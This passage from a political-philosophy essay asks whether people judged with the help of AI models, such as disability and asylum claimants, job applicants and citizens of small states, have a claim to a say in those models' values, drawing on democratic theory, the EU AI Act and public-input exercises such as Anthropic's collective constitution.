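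| Citizen of a small state that depends on a foreign model | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

The citizen claiming a benefit is the easiest case for the no-transfer view to handle. Like the Lazylanders, she can vote to stop the borrowing, and if nobody has told the legislature about the model, the obvious remedy is to tell it. Under conditional transfer, she also has no claim on the developer as long as the agency tests each version before using it. If the agency accepts every update untested because it has nobody who could test one, she has a claim on the developer too, but only about the norms that decide cases like hers.

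The job applicant has a weaker claim on all three views. The employer has little authority over her, so she has no claim to a say in its rules that could extend to the developer. Even full transfer covers only people whom a decision binds. This result is odd, because a man given a small fine by an office that uses the model would have a claim to a say in the model's values, while a woman whom the same model has screened out of forty jobs would not. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to count effects as well as subjection.

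The asylum claimant is a hard case for the view that claims to a say do not transfer to the developer. He is fully subject to the state deciding his claim, which may send him back to a country where he fears persecution, but he cannot vote to drop the model. Andrić's reasons for denying the Lazylanders a vote do not apply to him, because he did not choose to borrow the norm and the developer did not train the model to govern its own staff.

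A defender of no transfer can reply that the man's real complaint is against the state, which gives him no voice in how it decides asylum claims. According to Andrić, even tourists have some claim to take part in a country's elections because its laws govern them during their stay, although other considerations outweigh that claim. A person who may live in the country for years has a much stronger claim. But if the state ignores it, the developer does not automatically have to make up for that.

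Conditional transfer helps the asylum claimant less than one might expect. A ministry with its own specialists, like the British Home Office, could probably inspect its summarising tool and replace it. The norm is then within the ministry's control, so the claim stays with the ministry, where he has no vote. The condition should arguably depend on the person as well as the institution, because a ministry's power to change a norm protects only people who can help make it act. With that amendment, the claimant could ask the developer to hear him, or an organisation that speaks for him, about how its model summarises interviews.

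The small state has the opposite problem. Imagine a country of 400,000 people whose language only one company's models handle well. Its citizens can vote to drop the model, but its benefits office would then have no usable model. Under the no-transfer view, they would have to rely on this power, which they can rarely use in practice. Full transfer would give them votes on the model's values, but if a billion people could vote, this country would cast one in every 2,500 votes. Conditional transfer suits them best, because it gives them a claim about the norms they are stuck with and does not make them compete with everyone who uses the model for any purpose.

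Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* adds a reason to take their claim seriously. As an Italian living in Britain, she felt more wronged by her exclusion from the 2016 Brexit referendum than from that year's American presidential election, although the election probably mattered more to her. Britain could easily have let long-term residents from the European Union vote, but letting the whole world vote for an American president was not feasible. She had also moved to Britain on terms that the referendum threatened to change without giving her a say. A state that has rebuilt its benefits office around a model is in a similar position when the developer changes how the model judges people. Valentini admits that one can dispute whether the terms really changed, since every member state always had the right to leave the Union. A developer could likewise point to a contract clause that lets it update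 the model.

### Other users, endless electorates and second votes

The most practical objection to transfer is that it gives outsiders power over tools that other people use. The model that summarises disability claims may also help accountants look for fraud. If claimants voted to stop it from flagging conflicting dates, it would be less useful to the accountants. Andrić gives a principled version of this objection, arguing that if a federal law does not apply in one member state, that state's citizens should not vote on it, because their votes would reduce the self-government of the people who have to obey it.

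This counts heavily against giving everyone a vote on all of a model's values. It counts less against a claim to a say in how the model treats benefit files, provided the developer can change that without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. Developers cannot always do so, since training a model for one setting can change how it behaves in others. Where they can't, the accountants have as good a claim to be heard as the claimants.

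Another objection is that the electorate would have no limit. Decisions that use a popular model bind people in dozens of countries, so companies would have Goodin's worldwide electorate, which many theorists thought absurd for states. It is also unclear why the claim should stop at the developer. If it passes up the chain because each company supplies some of the standard, it could also pass to the people who ranked the sample answers and to the crime writers from whose novels the model learned to treat a changed story as suspect. Full transfer has no obvious answer to this, but conditional transfer directs the claim to whoever can now change the norm, which excludes the novelists.

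The claim can also be limited to certain decisions. Goodin suggests in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that foreigners might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, much as federal systems divide subjects between levels of government. A developer could similarly consult asylum claimants about interview summaries but not about other decisions.

The remaining objection is that transfer counts people twice. A citizen would help to choose the legislature that controls the agency and would also influence the model the agency uses. Her neighbour, whose claim went to an office with no AI, would only help to choose the legislature. People already belong to several governing bodies, such as a town, a nation and a school council, and nobody complains that a parent votes in all three. But those bodies mostly decide different things, while the agency and the developer can both settle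 how a changed date counts. The objection therefore has some force against giving the citizen a full vote in both places, but none against giving a say to the asylum claimant, who does not yet have one in either.

### Influence in proportion to what is at stake

Much of this trouble comes from requiring equal votes. The all-affected principle can be applied without that requirement, and it then supports a claim to a say for the asylum claimant and even the job applicant, without anyone having to show that the developer rules either of them.

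Fung (2013) proposes in *The Principle of Affected Interests* that people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect their important interests. The principle applies to companies and foreign bodies as well as governments. A developer affects someone deeply if its model helps to decide their asylum claim, even once, and regularly if its model screens their applications every month. Someone who only gets a dull film recommendation has no claim to influence the developer.

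People with more at stake would most naturally have more influence, although Fung leaves the details for another occasion. Fung and Gray point out that familiar institutions already work roughly like this. A parent-teacher association, for example, admits a school's parents and teachers but not the rest of the neighbourhood. But Robert Dahl noticed the uncomfortable consequence that people who pay more tax might deserve more of a say. By the same logic, a bank that spends millions on a model could claim more influence over it than a refugee.

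*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), by the political theorist Mark Warren, avoids this by measuring only two interests. One is self-development, which depends on things like education, health care and an income. The other is self-determination, people's ability to govern their own lives and share in governing what they do together. On this scale, an allowance that keeps a disabled woman housed counts for far more than a bank's profit. Warren also distinguishes equal entitlements, such as the vote, from entitlements based on need, such as cancer treatment. A say in how a model treats disability files would depend on need. Warren's approach seems the most promising way to limit the electorate, though someone would still have to weigh the claimants' interests against the accountants'.

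Fung counts more things as "influence" than most people would. In an example about wages, workers have influence if they can bargain with their employer or vote for politicians who set a minimum wage. They also have it, even if they do nothing, when generous welfare benefits make them less dependent on the job or their community's customs favour fair pay. For a developer, the equivalents might be an organisation of disabled people that negotiates with it, a legislature that regulates it, agencies that would stop using its model if claimants lost too many appeals, and engineers whose professional habits make them test for unfairness.

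This list is weak because almost any decent company could say it satisfied the last item. Fung accepts that influence must reach some threshold and be fairly distributed before it counts as democratic, since even dictators respond to the public enough to avoid a revolt. A reasonable threshold would require at least one way for people to press their own view. The disability claimant can do this through her legislature, but the asylum claimant has no way to do it unless somebody creates one.

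An advocacy group could be that route. Fung thinks charities such as Oxfam give the world's poor some influence over trade rules, whether or not the charities properly represent them. But Fung also describes a study in which leaders of international charities said they ought to answer to the people they help but in practice answered mainly to donors and board members. A refugee charity that advises a developer could have the same problem, especially if the developer pays for its time.

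Valentini rejects the principle as a general answer to who should decide, and she finds exceptions even to the duty to consider the people a decision affects. A university choosing a lecturer should treat the candidates fairly, but it should not give the job to whoever needs it most. Her approach starts from the purpose of a practice, and it still favours some consultation. Asylum interviews exist to find out who is in danger, and claimants know things about danger that officers and engineers do not. A developer that sells a tool for those interviews therefore has good reason to consult claimants. A developer of a hiring tool has much less reason to consult job applicants about who is the best applicant.

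Valentini also gives the example of a neighbourhood that holds a referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify its streets. A resident who has no interest in the scheme does not vote, and it is doubtful that she must pay for it merely because she could have voted. Likewise, a developer could not justify a bad norm about changed dates by showing that it had invited claimants to take part in a poll.

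### What institutions can offer

A measure gives people a say if it lets them influence the standard that an institution or company will apply. It gives them a remedy if it corrects or compensates for what happened in their own case. People can need both. The disability claimant wants her allowance, and she may also want the next person with two onset dates to be treated differently.

Public review before purchase would give people a say. The agency could announce which product it intends to buy, let organisations of disabled people submit test files, and publish its reasons if it rejected their advice. Asylum claimants could also take part, since the review would not require citizenship. It would take place before the agency signs a contract, when the agency has most power over its suppliers. But somebody has to notice that a purchase is coming, and an essay from Publix, a journalism centre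 in Berlin, calls journalists and activists the essential catalyst for democratic control of AI.

Works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in many European firms, can give workers a say. German law requires a works council's consent to an employer's guidelines for selecting people to hire, transfer or dismiss, including guidelines drawn up with the help of AI. The council could refuse a vague criterion such as "a good fit". It might do this better than a regulator because, as Fung notes, many workplaces discriminate through informal habits of mentoring and evaluation that general laws miss, and groups of employees and managers have sometimes found and corrected these habits. Job applicants have no seat on the council, so they depend on its members to care about who is hired.

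The European Union's AI Act requires less, and its duties on deployers, the institutions that use high-risk systems, are not yet in force. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, public benefits, asylum and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other European safety laws cover.

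Employers will then have to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk system in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They will not need a works council's consent under this rule, though the Act allows countries to keep stronger rules for workers. Deployers will also have to tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes. Notice does not give people a say or a remedy, but it is hard to ask for either without knowing about the model.

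Public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, as the German engineering association VDE describes. An agency that took this duty seriously might discover the problem with changed dates before any claimant did. But the Act requires the agency only to consider claimants, not to give them a say in the assessment.

The Act's most useful right for the claimant is probably the right to an explanation. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, says that people can ask the deployer for a clear account of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. They can do so if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone refused asylum could use this right just as a citizen could. With an explanation,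 the claimant could show on appeal that the officer had relied on a summary that left out the doctor's letter, which would help her get a remedy. But she can demand the explanation only from the agency, and it would not give her a say in the model.

This right will probably do little before December 2027. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the amendment does not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the ones postponed. The transparency duties that have applied since 2 August 2026, which Angene (2026) sets out for employers in *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, do not help here because they mostly concern chatbots and generated content, and the claimant never spoke to the model.

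A tool that only writes summaries might fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for an assessment, unless they profile people. An agency would argue that its summaries are preparatory. A lawyer for the claimant could answer that calling her account "inconsistent" amounts to profiling, so the exemption may depend on that one word.

An appeal is the clearest example of a remedy. If a tribunal reads the letter and grants the allowance, the claimant gets what she was owed, but the model still treats dates as it did before. An appeal can give her something like a say if the tribunal rules that officers may never rely on changed dates without looking for a medical explanation. Even then, the claimant only contributes an argument, and the tribunal chooses the standard. For the asylum claimant, who has no vote, such test cases may be the strongest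 influence available.

### What vendors can open up

The vendor can disclose the prompt it wrote and let the agency adjust the norms in its product, neither of which the agency or the developer can easily do for it. For example, the agency could choose whether summaries always report medical explanations and whether they list discrepancies first.

Neither gives the claimant a direct say. Adjustable norms give the agency control, which helps her if she has influence over the agency. For the citizen claiming a benefit, they would remove most of the case for extending her claim to a say beyond the agency. They could make things worse for the asylum claimant if a ministry under pressure to refuse more claims chose the harshest setting. A vendor might therefore be right to fix some settings, such as one that prevents a summary from leaving out evidence of torture.

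The developer also has to disclose information to the vendor. The Act's rules on general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025, require developers to document their models for companies that build on them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these rules also apply to companies outside the Union that place models on the European market. This matters for citizens of small member states, whose governments could not on their own make a foreign developer document anything but can vote on a law that binds it across the Union. Small states outside the Union do not have that vote to help them.

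Developers can limit their duties by ruling out certain uses. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that, under draft European Commission guidance, companies offering multi-purpose systems should exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or the heavier duties for high-risk systems will apply to them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes a similar exception for a provider that expressly forbade anyone to turn its system into a high-risk one.

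These exceptions are fair to a developer that really tries to keep its model out of benefits offices. They would be much less fair to claimants if a developer banned this use in its contracts but kept serving agencies it knew were ignoring the ban. The consistency requirement gives some protection against this. It also gives agencies a reason to prefer suppliers that accept the duties, because an agency that uses a forbidden model cannot expect much help finding out how the model treats a changed date.

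### Public input into a model's values

Developers have occasionally asked the public what values a model should have. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative of the population. The participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how an AI system should behave and contributed 1,127 statements of their own. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained a small experimental model on them. This model did about as well at language and mathematics as one trained on principles that Anthropic's staff had written, and it showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, including disability.

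The exercise also had a small effect on Claude 3. The public's principles gave more attention to people with disabilities than Anthropic's did, and in 2024 the company added a principle on disability rights from this research to the model's constitution. A woman with a disability claim could reasonably be pleased that a thousand strangers had raised the subject, but a general principle about respecting disabled people would not settle whether the model should mention a letter on page 71. Anthropic has since replaced that constitution too.

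The participants had influence, but it is doubtful that they had a say in the full sense, because Anthropic remained free to take one principle and leave the rest. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun public deliberation about values, but that neither has fully incorporated the results into its models. The sample was also limited to Americans, so it included no claimants from other countries and no citizens of the small state, and it could have included someone seeking asylum in the United States only by chance.

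A developer could do better by choosing whom to invite based on the norm being decided. To decide how its model should treat changed dates, it could ask people with fluctuating illnesses, refugees who have been through interviews, and officials who must detect false claims. Asking them without promising to adopt or answer their recommendation would be public opinion research. They would have a say if the developer promised beforehand to either adopt their recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing, and if they could return to test the next version.

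Steingrüber and Baum warn against confusing such a procedure with developers' training techniques. Paying people to rank answers does not by itself make the choice of values democratic, because the company may have written the rankers' instructions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective input should shape a system's objectives and design as well as its data.

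Steingrüber and Baum also show how experts and the public could divide the work of identifying the reasons that bear on a case, judging how strong each is, and combining them into a rule. Claimants may be best at identifying reasons. They can explain that they sometimes date an illness from the first symptom and sometimes from the diagnosis. Doctors and statisticians can say how often honest people give different dates. How many genuine claimants it is acceptable to refuse to catch one false claim is a political question. For a public benefit, the legislature has a better right to answer it than the experts or the developer.

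One could defend public input on the ground that it produces better rules, without any theory of who is ruled. The usual support is Condorcet's jury theorem. In its simplest form, it holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. But most people know little about fluctuating illnesses and may share the crime novelists' suspicion of a changed story. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This is another reason to seek out people with relevant experience instead of polling everyone.

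### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) makes five objections to the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. The call does not answer a real demand for legitimacy, and it duplicates existing structures of government. Participation uses resources in a way that leads to injustice. It is morally short-sighted, so it creates new oversights and moral problems. Finally, it is the wrong response to the injustices that make people want it.

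Advocates of participation usually give too little attention to the resources it requires. If ten developers each revised their models' values twice a year, and a proper response took one person two weeks, an organisation of disabled people would need forty weeks of work a year, most of a full-time post, on top of any work with vendors or agencies. A bank or an association of employers could easily afford this. As the number of consultations grows, the results may increasingly reflect the views of those who can pay to take part. Developers could reduce the problem by paying participants and consulting jointly, though these payments might make participants less independent.

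The objection about duplication is strong for the citizen claiming a benefit, because she already has a legislature, an agency and a court. If all three worked well, she would have little need to meet with the developer. The objection about legitimacy is less convincing as a general claim, because a developer that shares in ruling people has to justify its power. It does hold for the many choices that don't involve ruling anyone, such as how a model formats a table.

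Himmelreich's alternative is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. An agency could do that by holding a public review before it buys a model, publishing its tests and giving claimants' organisations a right to a response. It could also extend these rights to people without a vote, which would give the asylum claimant a voice where the state decides his case. This would be better for him than an invitation from the developer, because the ministry can change its tools, officer training and instructions, whereas the developer can change only the model. It would help the small state's citizens less, because even an open and attentive benefits office would still be unable to alter the only model that works in their language.
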